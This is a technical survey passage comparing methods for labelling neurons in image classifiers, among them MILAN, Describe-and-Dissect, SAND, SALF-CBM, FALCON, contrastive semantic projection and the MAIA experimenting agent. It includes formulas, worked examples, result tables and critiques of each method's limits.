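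The captioner handles each top image $x_j$ in three steps:

1. A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet processes the whole image, and the program keeps the activation maps from five of its layers.
2. The program shrinks the neuron's mask $m_j$ to the size of each map, multiplies the two position by position and adds up the products.
3. The sums form one list of 3,904 numbers for the image. A second network reads the 15 lists and writes the description word by word, deciding afresh at each word how much weight to give each image.

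For channel $c$ of the ResNet-101, with activation map $g_c(x_j)$, the second step is

$$v_{j,c} = \sum_{h,w} m_j(h, w)\; g_c(x_j)(h, w)$$

The mask acts on the activation maps, after the ResNet-101 has processed the full image. In that network's deep layers, a value inside the mask also depends on pixels far outside it, so the captioner still receives information about the surroundings. Hernandez and colleagues intended some of this, since they wanted the captioner to pay "most (but not exclusive) attention" to the active regions. This extra information may explain why MILAN wrote "athletes" for a neuron whose active regions showed the crowd.

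### Why MILAN's labels can be too generic

A captioner on its own tends to prefer descriptions that fit almost anything. MILAN corrects for this with pointwise mutual information, which compares how likely a description $d$ is for this neuron's regions $E$ with how likely it is for any neuron:

$$\mathrm{wpmi}(d) = \log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

The captioner supplies the first probability, and a small language model trained only on the text of the human descriptions supplies the second. CLIP-Dissect's WPMI applies the same correction to single words.

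In this invented example, the captioner considers "objects" twice as likely as "splashes of water", but people use "objects" 250 times as often.

| Description | $p(d \mid E)$ | $p(d)$ | Score, $\lambda = 0$ | Score, $\lambda = 0.2$ | Score, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Objects" | 0.04 | 0.05 | −3.22 | −2.62 | −0.22 |
| "Splashes of water" | 0.02 | 0.0002 | −3.91 | −2.21 | 4.61 |

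Without the correction, "objects" scores highest. With the full correction ($\lambda = 1$), "splashes of water" scores highest by a wide margin, but the formula also penalises common words such as "the", and the descriptions stop reading like English. Hernandez and colleagues chose $\lambda = 0.2$.

At that setting the correction is weak. A description that people use 250 times less often gains only a factor of about 3. If the captioner had given "splashes of water" a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.02, "objects" would have scored higher. MILAN also applies the formula only to the 50 or so descriptions that the captioner's search returns, so a specific description to which the captioner assigns a low probability never gets a score.

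The training data probably add to the problem. When three people describe the same neuron differently, a vague phrase is a safe guess. For neurons outside its training set, MILAN's descriptions averaged 2.7 words and used about 1,000 different words, while people's averaged 4.5 words and used about 4,600. MILAN described a neuron that responds to sea life as "similar color patterns". Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* that giving every neuron the label "depictions" matched the human descriptions better than any labelling method did. They attribute this to noise and disagreement in the descriptions.

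### Adding crops to the probing set

Bai and colleagues also argue that a captioner trained from scratch on so few descriptions does badly on neurons unlike those it learned from. Their own method, Describe-and-Dissect, requires no training. It combines existing captioning, summarising and image-generation models, and users can replace any of them with a newer one.

It uses the activation map to make crops. For each top image, the program first separates high values in the map from low ones with Otsu's method, a standard technique for dividing a picture into foreground and background. The method tries every possible threshold and keeps the one that maximises

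$$\sigma_B^2 = W_b W_f (\mu_b - \mu_f)^2$$

where $W_f$ and $W_b$ are the shares of values above and below the threshold, and $\mu_f$ and $\mu_b$ are their averages. Suppose a map of 49 values has 40 zeros, six 2s and three 10s. A threshold between 0 and 2 gives 3.3, and one between 2 and 10 gives 5.5, so only the three 10s count as foreground.

The program then draws a box around each foreground region and crops the largest ones, skipping any that overlap too much with an earlier crop. (The paper gives the limit as an IoU of 4, presumably a misprint, since IoU can't exceed 1.)

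Unlike Network Dissection, which uses one threshold per neuron, Otsu's method sets a new threshold for every image, so it finds a foreground in any activation map that isn't completely flat. Even if a neuron responds to a kitchen as a whole, the crops will show only the part of each image where its activation was highest.

The crops join the original images in the probing set, and the network processes them like any other image. The neuron's top images are then chosen from this combined set by mean response. This ranking also helps filter out bad crops, since a crop that cuts away something the neuron depends on will produce a weak response and drop out, while a crop filled by the right pattern will rise. The filter is imperfect because enlarging a crop also enlarges the pattern, and a neuron that detects fine stripes may not respond to broad ones.

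### Whole images can bring the error back

Describe-and-Dissect keeps the uncropped images because captions based on crops alone can be wrong. For one Layer 3 neuron in ResNet-50, the crops were so small that the captions became unreliable, and the full images made it clearer that the neuron responds to dogs. Bai and colleagues also note that FALCON, which uses only crops, tends to miss concepts that belong to the whole image.

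Bai and colleagues' other example supports the opposite conclusion. For a Layer 1 neuron, the crops led to the label "blue" and the full images led to "aquatic". "Blue" is probably the better label, because the neuron's receptive field is only 35 pixels, which is too small for an underwater scene. Bai and colleagues treat "aquatic" as the more nuanced concept, missing from the crop-based label, but including the full images reintroduced the same mistake as CLIP-Dissect's label "underwater".

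A user could reduce this risk by using crops in early layers and adding full images only in layers whose receptive fields are wide enough to cover a scene.

### From captions to five candidate labels

BLIP, a captioning model, writes a caption for each top image. GPT-3.5, a language model, removes unnecessary detail from each caption, then proposes a label of one to five words for what most of the captions have in common. The program repeats the second step to get five candidate labels.

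The language model receives BLIP's captions but no images, so it can only summarise what the captions contain. If they are "a zebra in a field" and "a man in a shirt", the summary cannot recover the stripes that appear in both images.

The prompt also affects the wording. It includes two worked examples, with the answers "multicolored textiles" and "red-themed scenes", and early neurons in ResNet-50 receive similar labels, such as "blue-themed oceanic scenes" and "red-themed produce and backgrounds". Unlike "underwater", these labels include the colour, but they attach it to scenes and objects that neurons so early in the network can barely detect.

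### Choosing among the candidates with generated images

The last step tests the candidates on new pictures. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, makes ten pictures of each candidate, and the program ranks all 50 pictures by the neuron's mean response. For each candidate, the program takes the five best ranks, squares them and averages the squares.

For example, if the best pictures of "striped fabric" rank 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, their mean squared rank is 103 / 5 = 20.6. If those of "zebras" rank 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10, theirs is 282 / 5 = 56.4. Lower is better, so "striped fabric" is ahead.

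The final score also takes into account how closely the generated pictures resemble the neuron's original top images:

$$\mathrm{score}_j = (N - \mathrm{rank}_j) \cdot \mathrm{similarity}_j$$

Here $N = 5$, and $\mathrm{rank}_j$ is the candidate's place when the candidates are ordered by their averages. The best candidate gets a factor of 4, the second a factor of 3 and the last a factor of 0. The similarity is the average similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the candidate's pictures and those of the top images. The second candidate can win only if its similarity is at least a third higher than the leader's, so the winner usually depends on the neuron's response.

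Generated pictures can show one thing without another that always appears with it in the probing set. For example, a neuron that responds only when a zebra is present will not respond to a picture of striped fabric.

Bai and colleagues measured what the step adds by asking people to rate labels from 1 to 5, with and without it.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 3.54 | 3.77 | 4.00 | 4.02 |
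| Candidate chosen with generated images | 3.54 | 4.00 | 4.24 | 4.13 |

They suggest that Layer 1 did not improve because its candidates are all alike. If so, choosing among them would not help, and a better label would require better captions. The raters also judged labels by the top images, so a label that correctly named the cause of the response but not the most obvious thing in the images could have received a lower rating.

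The process returns a fluent label even when there may be nothing to describe. In a ResNet-50 trained to classify satellite images, 41.65% of Layer 4 neurons got labels about fishing. When Bai and colleagues removed those neurons, accuracy on each of the ten land types did not change, so they concluded that the neurons are irrelevant to the task.

Alternatively, the neurons may never respond to anything. All images would then tie, and the "top" images would be the first in the probing set, which included ImageNet. ImageNet's first class is the tench, a fish often photographed with the angler who caught it. A user should check that a neuron responds to some images before reading its label.

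### Masking the image before CLIP scores it

A box is a poor fit for a region that is curved, thin or in several pieces. Srinivas, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025), in *SAND*, hide the irrelevant pixels instead. SAND stands for Spatially-Aware open-set Network Dissection, and it combines the neuron's mask from Network Dissection with the open vocabulary of CLIP-Dissect:

1. The activation map for a highly activating image shows where the neuron responds.
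2. A threshold, $\eta$, turns the map into a mask over the image.
3. The program blocks out the parts of the image outside the mask.
4. CLIP compares what is still visible with the concepts in the list, and the best match provides the label.

SAND masks the image itself, so CLIP receives none of the hidden pixels. MILAN applies its mask after the ResNet-101 has already mixed in information from the surroundings. If a neuron responds only to the wheels of a car, SAND's masked image contains the wheels and whatever lies close to them. SAND can still label the neuron "car" if CLIP associates wheels strongly with cars, but CLIP no longer has the doors, windows and number plate as evidence.

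Masking can also show how a network recognises an object. For example, a neuron may respond to a dog's ears but never to its body. The full images would suggest the label "dog", while the masked ones could suggest "ear".

### SAND's concept list

Srinivas and colleagues compiled more than 190,000 concepts from product descriptions in an online catalogue and captions from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They extracted nouns, noun phrases, verbs and adjectives, and dropped phrases longer than four words. The concepts include colours, textures and patterns as well as objects, parts, scenes and actions.

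That is over nine times as many entries as the 20,000 common words that CLIP-Dissect used, and they suit the task better. People write product descriptions and captions about visible things, so the list should contain fewer words like "bibliographic". Short phrases also allow labels such as "white background", which a list of single words can't include.

The program puts each concept into more than a dozen sentences, including "a photo of a small …", "a blurry photo of a …" and "There is a … in the scene", and combines CLIP's results for them to reduce the influence of any one phrasing. All the sentences suit objects but read oddly with an adjective such as "striped", which may put colours and textures at a disadvantage. Changing the wording may not help. La Rosa and Gilpin got worse labels when they tried phrases better suited to neurons, though they used segmentation models instead of CLIP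 alone.

### How much the mask threshold matters

SAND's main experiments use $\eta = 0.10$. To test how much the labels depend on this value, Srinivas and colleagues relabelled 50 neurons in each of two ResNet-50 layers using three other values.

| $\eta$ | Layer 1: identical labels | Layer 4: identical labels | Layer 1: average similarity | Layer 4: average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 76% | 86% | 0.967 | 0.980 |
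| 0.15 | 78% | 86% | 0.971 | 0.974 |
| 0.20 | 78% | 88% | 0.969 | 0.979 |

The similarity is between the embeddings of the old and new labels, and an identical label counts as 1. Srinivas and colleagues conclude that the results aren't sensitive to the threshold. They attribute the lower figures in Layer 1 to its finer maps, where the threshold affects the mask's shape more.

Agreement on 76% to 88% of labels is high, given that there are 190,000 concepts to choose from. Raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.20 also changed no more labels than raising it to 0.15. Many of the changes may therefore have been between near-synonyms that fit almost equally well, so that any small disturbance would change the label.

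The average similarities include the unchanged labels, so they overstate how similar the changed labels are to the originals. In Layer 1 at $\eta = 0.05$, 24% of labels changed, and their average similarity must have been about 0.86 to produce the overall figure of 0.967. Whether 0.86 is high depends on how similar the embeddings of two unrelated labels are, and in CLIP's text embeddings that baseline can be well above 0.

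Stable labels can still be wrong. A label can also stay the same across thresholds because CLIP recognises the object from almost any fragment of it, and then changing the threshold will never reveal the error. Srinivas and colleagues point to a Layer 1 neuron whose label fits its top images but does not describe what makes it respond, a mistake exposed by pictures generated from the label.

### SAND on chest X-rays

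Srinivas and colleagues also applied SAND to a ResNet-50 trained on chest X-rays. They replaced the concept list with the labels from existing X-ray collections, plus signs of each disease that GPT-3.5 suggested, such as "volume loss" and "crowded vessels" for a collapsed lung. They added "no findings" for normal X-rays, and used the single phrase "a chest x-ray containing …".

To see whether the labels made sense, they looked at Layer 4 neurons that strongly influence the network's score for a given diagnosis.

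| Diagnosis | Labels of influential neurons | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural thickening (of the lining around the lungs) | "Irregular, nodular thickening" | Good |
| Cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) | "Enlarged heart silhouette" | Good |
| Pneumonia | "Scarring or thickening" | Partial |
| Atelectasis (a collapsed lung) | "Visualization of abdominal contents in chest", "Enlarged Cardiomediastinum" | Poor |
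| Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) | "Abdominal contents in chest" | Poor |

Three neurons had the label for pleural thickening and two had the one for an enlarged heart, so each good match appeared in more than one neuron. But these are selected examples, so an error rate can't be calculated from them.

A poor match may mean either that the label is wrong or that it is right and the network bases its diagnosis on something unexpected. For the collapsed lung, both labels could be nearly right. A lung that loses volume can pull the diaphragm up and the structures around the heart to one side. A neuron that detects these shifts would be active near the abdomen and the heart, and CLIP might label the structures there instead of their movement.

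A more serious limitation is that the concept list was built from findings and their signs. CLIP can only return what is on the list, so a neuron that responds to the markings of a particular hospital would probably still get the name of a disease. Masking the image might make this worse, since a clinician who could see the whole X-ray might notice the marking. Anyone who uses such labels to check a medical model should add concepts for letters, wires, borders and other things the model ought to ignore.

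### Red circles and neurons with assigned names

In *Show and Tell*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025) start with a name and train a neuron to match it, rather than finding a name for an existing neuron. Their method, SALF-CBM, adds a layer to a trained network. Each neuron in this layer stands for one concept and has its own activation map, and the network classifies the image from these neurons alone.

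Training this layer requires a score for each concept at each position, which CLIP doesn't provide by default. Benou and Riklin Raviv get one by drawing a red circle on the image, which leaves the rest of the image visible. CLIP's scores then tend to reflect what is inside the circle, perhaps because people often circle things in red in pictures online.

The process has four steps:

1. GPT lists features of each class and things that often appear with it. After filtering, ImageNet has 4,741 concepts.
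2. The program makes 49 copies of each training image, each with a circle at a different point on a 7 by 7 grid. CLIP scores every copy against every concept, which gives each concept a 7 by 7 map of scores.
3. The new layer learns to reproduce these maps from the original network's activation maps.
4. The program pools each concept map to one number, and a final layer learns to classify images from a small set of these numbers per class.

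The layer in step 3 uses 1×1 filters, so a concept's value at each position is a weighted sum of the original neurons' values at that position, with the same weights everywhere. For ResNet-50's 2,048 Layer 4 neurons and 4,741 concepts, the layer has about 9.7 million weights, no more than a version without positions would have.

Training compares the two sets of maps one concept and one position at a time. Let $q$ be the layer's values for a concept at one position across all training images, and $p$ the corresponding CLIP scores. The layer learns to maximise

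$$\mathrm{sim}(q, p) = \frac{\bar{q} \cdot \bar{p}}{\lVert \bar{q} \rVert\, \lVert \bar{p} \rVert}$$

where the bar means that the program subtracts the average and then cubes each entry. Cubing emphasises strong matches. An entry of 0.5 is 5 times as large as one of 0.1 before cubing and 125 times as large afterwards.

Because the average is over images and not positions, the training doesn't require a map to be higher on the object than elsewhere. If the presence of a dog raises CLIP's score for "dog" wherever the circle is, the layer will learn that too. The method therefore relies entirely on the circle to distinguish one position from another.

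The *Supplementary Materials for Show and Tell* (2025) report how well the finished network classifies ImageNet with different circles and grids.

| Radius of circle | 5 by 5 grid | 7 by 7 grid | 9 by 9 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 pixels | 74.17% | 74.67% | 75.06% |
| 32 pixels | 74.37% | 75.32% | 75.22% |
| 37 pixels | 75.01% | 75.31% | 75.22% |

Benou and Riklin Raviv chose the 7 by 7 grid and the 32-pixel radius, which also did best on bird species. The differences are small, and classification accuracy does not measure whether a concept map is high in the right place. The final layer uses only the pooled maps, so a network could classify well even if its concept maps were high in the wrong places.

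The maps let a user list the strongest concepts in a selected region of the image. A user can also reduce the strength of "tennis ball" in one corner and see whether the classification changes. However, the names apply only to the new neurons, and the original ones remain unlabelled. Each new neuron is named after the concept it was trained to match, but it may match that concept only partly.

### Crops, masks and circles compared

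A box crop, a mask and a circle treat a thin diagonal pattern, such as a rope, differently. A diagonal rope 200 pixels long and 10 wide covers 2,000 pixels. The smallest upright box around it covers about 22,000, so the rope makes up only 9% of the crop. A perfect mask would keep only the rope. A circle with a radius of 32 pixels encloses about 3,200 pixels, and the rope fills at most about 20% of them.

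| | Crop | Mask | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular shapes | Includes everything in the box | Follows the outline, if the map is fine enough | Ignores the outline |
| Background | Removes what is outside the box | Removes nearly all of it | Keeps all of it |
| Context | Mostly lost | Almost entirely lost | Kept |
| Position and size | Centres and enlarges the pattern | Unchanged | Unchanged |
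| What CLIP receives | An ordinary picture, perhaps blurred | Fragments surrounded by blank areas | An ordinary picture with a mark on it |

Cropping has an advantage over masking because it moves the pattern to the centre of the image, and Chew and colleagues found that CLIP is worse at recognising objects away from the centre. Masking leaves a small pattern in a corner where it was, surrounded by blank space.

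Sannomiya and Hotta (2025), in *Accuracy Improvement of Neuron Concept Discovery Using CLIP with Grad-CAM-Based Attention Regions*, crop each image to the region that Grad-CAM highlights. They object that WWW, another labelling method, always crops to the centre, which may contain things unrelated to the concept. Grad-CAM highlights the parts of an image that contribute most to the network's output, so its region may differ from the one where a particular neuron is active.

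The main worry with masks is that CLIP learned from complete pictures. In the texture tests by Eppel and colleagues, a black background helped CLIP match textures, but changing the shape of the patch still lowered its score sharply. Masks for the same neuron have a different outline in every image, so the outlines may interfere with CLIP's matching even after the background is removed.

Circles change the picture least, so they probably disrupt CLIP least, but they are also the least effective at excluding a misleading object. A circle on a zebra's flank leaves the whole zebra in view, so "zebra" may still score higher than "stripes". The red line could also raise the scores for "red" or "circle", though SALF-CBM's training removes any effect that is the same in every image.

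A mask or a tight crop works better for colours and textures, because their surroundings mislead CLIP. A circle or the full image is safer for scenes and for objects that are hard to recognise from a fragment. Comparing the labels these methods produce isn't enough to confirm this, because the methods also use different word lists and models.

### The limits of a 7 by 7 map

A mask can only be as precise as the activation map behind it. In layer 4 of ResNet-50, each neuron's map has 49 values, spaced 32 pixels apart in the image. If one value is high and the rest are 0, enlarging the map by bilinear interpolation and keeping every pixel above a tenth of the peak produces a rounded blob about 58 pixels wide, with an area of about 2,700 pixels.

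The blob has that shape whatever lies beneath it. If the neuron detects a dog's collar that is 60 pixels long and 10 high, about four fifths of the visible region shows something else, mostly the dog's neck. A higher threshold would shrink the blob, but it would cut off the ends of the collar before it removed all of the neck.

In Layer 1, the values are 4 pixels apart and the same calculation gives a blob about 7 pixels wide, so masks can follow a thin or curved pattern. But if the neuron is active at only a few positions, the visible fragments may be too small for CLIP to recognise anything. Masking is easiest to trust when the active region is large compared with the spacing between the map's values, as with a patch of fabric or a stretch of sky.

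### Where the neuron responds and what makes it respond

A high value in the activation map marks the centre of a receptive field, but whatever caused that value can be anywhere in the field. According to the bell curve that Kim and colleagues fitted for Layer 4, a square 58 pixels wide accounts for only about 12% of the influence on the value at its centre. Some neurons will depend on a smaller area than this average, but a mask that shows only the active region may still hide most of the pixels that produced the response.

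Hiding the pixels outside the active region hardly matters for a uniform texture, because the hidden pixels look like the visible ones. It matters more when a pattern depends on how its parts are arranged. Srinivas and colleagues note that the neurons they labelled "checkerboard" and "spirals" are not active in the same places a person would use to recognise those patterns.

Hernandez and colleagues describe a neuron in a scene classifier that responds to grass near animals, but not to grass alone. Its active region is the grass, so if a mask hid the animals, CLIP would probably return "grass". That label would wrongly predict that the neuron responds to grass without animals.

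Passing the masked image back through the network would reveal the mistake, because the neuron should stop responding once the animals are gone. Describe-and-Dissect does something similar when it ranks its crops by the neuron's response, and SAND would need only one extra pass per masked image to run this check. However, the response may also fall because the blank areas are unfamiliar to the network, which, like CLIP, learned from complete pictures.

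## Separating a concept from its surroundings by contrast and experiment

A zebra's stripes and its coat occupy the same pixels, so a mask can't settle whether a neuron detects stripes or zebras. If the neuron responds to a zebra but not to a plain brown horse in the same grassland, then neither the horse-like body nor the grass is enough to activate it. Some methods search the probing set for contrast images like the horse photograph. Others generate or edit images and measure how the response changes.

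### FALCON: removing words that also fit weakly activating images

Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, introduced an early method of this kind, FALCON. They applied it mainly to the last layer before the output, where each neuron gives one number per image. It works in four steps:

1. The program selects the images to which the neuron responds very strongly, and uses Grad-CAM to crop each one to the region behind the response.
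2. CLIP finds the five captions that best fit each crop in LAION-400M, a large collection of captions from the web.
3. The program extracts the nouns, verbs, adjectives and noun phrases. A word's score for one image is CLIP's score for the best caption containing it, or 0 if no caption does. The program averages these over the images.
4. It captions a set of contrast images in the same way, without cropping, and discards every word that they produce.

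The contrast images for neuron $i$ are those that the network treats much like the top images in every other respect:

$$L_i = \{x : h_i(x) < \epsilon,\ \ h_{-i}(x) \cdot \bar{h}_{-i} \ge 0.7\}$$

Here $h_i(x)$ is the neuron's response, $\epsilon$ is its average response, $h_{-i}(x)$ lists the responses of all the other neurons in the layer, and $\bar{h}_{-i}$ is the average of that list over the top images.

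One neuron's top images showed komondors, dogs with a corded white coat. The two highest-scoring words were "white" and "dog", at 0.37 and 0.30. "Shaggy", "coat" and "komondor" came next, followed by "corded" at 0.16. The contrast images also produced "white" and "dog", so FALCON kept only the other four.

That is a better description, but the reasoning behind it is incomplete. A weak response to smooth white dogs shows that being a white dog is not enough to activate the neuron. Whiteness could still matter, since the neuron might need a coat that is both shaggy and white. FALCON deletes the word either way. It also deletes "background" for every neuron, as a word that names no concept, so it could not have labelled the white-background detector that CLIP-Dissect missed.

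In a user study of 115 neurons and groups of neurons, participants chose FALCON's words as the best description 86% of the time, MILAN's 13% and Network Dissection's 0.1%. They saw the top images and the contrast images, and had to pick the words that fitted only the top ones. FALCON selects words by the same rule, so the test favoured it.

FALCON also covers few neurons, because it needs more than ten images that activate a neuron very strongly. Only about 20% of the neurons that Kalibhat and colleagues examined had that many, so they turned to groups of neurons. For example, one neuron responded to both rockets and morel mushrooms, and another to fly agaric mushrooms and coral, but the images that activated both neurons showed only morels. *CoSy* (2024), which compares labelling methods, reports that FALCON could be applied only to layers 2 to 4 of a ResNet-18.

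### SemanticLens: one average embedding per neuron

SemanticLens represents a neuron by a point in CLIP's embedding space instead of a list of words. Dreyer and colleagues trace the neuron's response back to the pixels of each top image and crop away the areas that contribute less than 1% of the highest contribution. They then average the CLIP embeddings of the crops:

$$\vartheta_k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \phi(x_j)$$

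where $\phi(x_j)$ is the embedding of crop $j$. On ImageNet, the average settles down with about 30 crops. The neuron gets the label whose text embedding is most similar to $\vartheta_k$, or no label if none is similar enough.

Averaging the crops' embeddings reduces the influence of anything that varies between the crops, such as a tree in one and a fence in another, but not of surroundings that appear in all of them. If every top image shows a zebra, the average embedding represents the horse-like body as fully as the stripes.

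### Projecting out what the contrast images share

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (CSP) extends SemanticLens to deal with these constant surroundings. For each top image $x^+$, the program finds the image $x^-$ with the most similar CLIP embedding among those that activate the neuron less than average. It then removes part of the direction they share:

$$v = \phi(x^+) - \gamma\, \langle \phi(x^+), \phi(x^-) \rangle\, \phi(x^-)$$

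The embeddings have length 1, and the angle brackets stand for the inner product. With $\gamma = 0$ nothing changes, and with $\gamma = 1$ the result has no component in the direction of the contrast image's embedding. The program adds up the results for all the pairs, giving more weight to images with stronger responses, and picks the label whose embedding has the highest inner product with the total.

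For example, in two dimensions, let the first coordinate stand for stripes and the second for a horse-like body. A zebra photograph has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), and its contrast image, a brown horse, has (0, 1). Their inner product is 0.8, so $v = (0.6,\ 0.8 - 0.8\gamma)$.

| Label | Text embedding | Score, $\gamma = 0$ | Score, $\gamma = 0.5$ | Score, $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stripes" | (1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
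| "Zebra" | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| "Horse" | (0, 1) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

The label changes from "zebra" to "stripes" once $\gamma$ exceeds 0.625, which is correct if the neuron detects stripes. But a neuron that responds only to zebras, and not to striped shirts, could have the same top images and the same brown horses as contrasts, so CSP would label it "stripes" too. FALCON has the same limitation. The CSP paper acknowledges it with the example of a neuron for cats in cartons, which CSP may label only "carton".

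CSP does not use location. It averages each ResNet activation map to one number, both to rank the top images and to select weakly activating ones, and it embeds whole images. It therefore addresses co-occurring concepts but not the other effects of pooling, which can even affect the contrast images. A 7 by 7 map with one value of 10 and zeros elsewhere has a mean of about 0.2, so an image that clearly contains the pattern in one spot could fall below the neuron's average and serve as a contrast. If CLIP's embedding reflects the pattern at all, the projection would then remove some of the information it should keep.

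### Results on ResNets and sparse autoencoders

The main experiment covered 200 neurons from the last stage of each of two ResNets, and 200 from each of two sparse autoencoders trained on CLIP's activations. The labels were class names from ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. Each label's score was the neuron's average response to generated pictures of that label, as a percentage of the neuron's highest response to any probing image.

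| Method | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | Autoencoder (Top-K) | Autoencoder (standard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 31.1 | 36.2 | 53.2 | 33.4 |
| SemanticLens | 28.2 | 35.3 | 50.4 | 29.0 |
| Linear Explanations | 31.0 | 34.6 | 53.7 | 29.2 |
| CSP, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 31.2 | 37.4 | 57.3 | 32.3 |
| CSP, $\gamma = 1$ | 34.4 | 37.1 | 57.2 | 34.7 |

Full projection beats all three older methods on every network. Its lead is clear on ResNet-50 and the Top-K autoencoder, but on ResNet-101 it beats CLIP-Dissect by about 1 point, with standard errors of about 2. Linear Explanations, however, best predicts responses across ordinary images, with an average correlation of 0.28, compared with 0.24 for CSP.

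Better candidate labels helped more than the projection did. A vision-language model compared nine top images with their nine contrast images and proposed labels that fitted only the top ones. Adding these labels to the original list raised CLIP-Dissect's score on ResNet-50 from 31.1 to 38.9, while switching from CLIP-Dissect to CSP with the original list raised it only to 34.4. CSP with the added labels scored 41.2. Labels proposed from the top images alone were nearly as useful, giving CSP 39.1, so most of the gain from adding labels comes from having more suitable words.

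The projection helps with some individual neurons. Nearly all the top images of one autoencoder neuron contained spiders, and other methods labelled it "spider" or "garden spider". Its contrast images showed spiders and insects without webs, and CSP labelled it "spider web". Generated pictures of webs activated the neuron strongly, but pictures of spiders did not. The label of a ResNet-50 neuron similarly changed from "resort area" to "thatch palm".

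The projection can also remove too much. For a neuron that detects elephants, the contrast images showed other animals from the same habitat. Removing what they shared also removed most of what makes an elephant an animal, and CSP chose "elephant tree", which is a plant. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the label was "African elephant".

### Skin lesions

Over-projection is worse when all the images look alike. The paper also tested CSP on 64 neurons of an autoencoder trained on a version of CLIP for skin lesions. The top and contrast images for these neurons had an average similarity of 0.96. For a single pair that similar, full projection would leave a vector only 0.28 times as long as the original, so small accidental differences could determine the label.

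When there were only eight diagnoses to choose from, labels from full projection had a correlation of 0.12 with the neurons' responses, the lowest of any method, compared with 0.21 for CLIP-Dissect. After a language model added labels based on both sets of images, CSP with $\gamma = 0.5$ had the highest correlation, 0.25, compared with 0.23 for CLIP-Dissect. The standard errors are about 0.02, so this difference is weak evidence that CSP is better here.

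Contrast did help with one neuron. Several methods labelled it "trichoscopic close-up", which describes how its top images were photographed. The contrast images were close-ups of the same type, and CSP chose "longitudinal nail streaks" instead. A mask would have done little to correct the original error, because the style of a photograph affects every pixel.

### MAIA: an agent that runs experiments

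When contrast images come only from the probing set, the right one may be missing, such as a horse in a particular pose or a spider without a web. An agent can make the missing image. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAIA, in which the vision-language model GPT-4V writes short programs to investigate a neuron. It usually begins with the neuron's top 15 images and lists several hypotheses. It then generates new images with Stable Diffusion or edits existing ones, reads the neuron's responses, revises the list and repeats until it settles on a label.

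MAIA tested one neuron with pictures of a bow tie on a pet and on a child, and another by adding antelope horns to a picture of a horse. For each picture, MAIA receives the neuron's response and a copy of the picture with the most active regions highlighted, so it uses spatial information as well as experiments. It can also prompt a fresh copy of GPT-4V to describe those regions without giving it the current hypotheses.

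Rott Shaham and colleagues tested the labels on 100 neurons of a ResNet-152. For each neuron, they generated pictures that should activate it if its label was right, and unrelated pictures that should not. The table shows the difference between the average responses to the two sets. Response sizes vary between layers, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Source of label | First convolution | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
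|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 3.85 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 3.37 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.99 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 5.49 |
| MAIA | 3.75 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 5.36 |
| Human experts | 4.67 | −0.18 | −0.12 | 2.01 | 5.90 |

MAIA does much better than MILAN in Layer 4, but overall it is no better than CLIP-Dissect, which runs no experiments. The test may hide part of MAIA's advantage, because generated images of zebras contain stripes, so the label "zebra" scores well for a stripe detector. The human experts used the same tools as MAIA but labelled only a quarter of the neurons, so their figures for each layer are based on only a few neurons.

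Testing labels is clearer with neurons when we already know what they detect. Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 artificial neurons from a program that finds named things in images. Some detect one concept, such as "stripes", some detect either of two, and some detect a concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges preferred MAIA's label to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons and to a human expert's in 53%. The program behind these neurons can't find edges or abstract shapes, so the test leaves out much of what early layers detect.

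MAIA also helped separate objects from backgrounds. A ResNet-18 had learned to recognise four dog breeds from pictures in which each breed had its own type of background. MAIA experimented on 50 of its neurons and picked 22 that seemed to respond to a breed whatever the background. A classifier using only those 22 was 83.7% accurate when the backgrounds changed, compared with 77.9% using all 50 and 78.6% using neurons chosen with MILAN's labels.

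MAIA's most worrying fault is confirmation bias. In one case, it generated an underwater picture that produced a higher response than any of the top images, then stopped experimenting and gave a label specific to that picture. The instructions may encourage this, because they tell the agent to update its hypotheses only when responses are higher than before, although a test that lowers the response is often more informative.

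The image tools also made mistakes, particularly when asked to leave something out, as in a flagpole without a flag. Replacing Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 3 raised the average response to matching pictures from 3.56 to 4.64 on ResNet-152. Rott Shaham and colleagues conclude that the tools limit the agent. But DALL-E 3 also made the test pictures, so the increase may instead be due to the agent finding labels that suit that generator.

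### Later agents and automatic checks

Later work has mostly kept MAIA's design but changed the models it uses. SAIA, from *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), looks for the visual attributes that a whole classifier depends on. It can use newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reuse results from earlier experiments in later ones. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a shortened version of MAIA's instructions with smaller models that run locally, and asks for a conclusion after 25 rounds. At 25 rounds per neuron, labelling the 3,904 neurons in ResNet-50's five main layers would take nearly 100,000 rounds.

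*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) applies contrast to neurons in monkeys' brains. A language model is given captions of the 15 images that activate a neuron most and the 15 that activate it least, and suggests what distinguishes them. Unlike FALCON and CSP, this step doesn't choose the two sets to resemble each other. If one set shows zebras and the other kitchens, the contrast doesn't show whether the neuron responds to stripes, hooves or grass.

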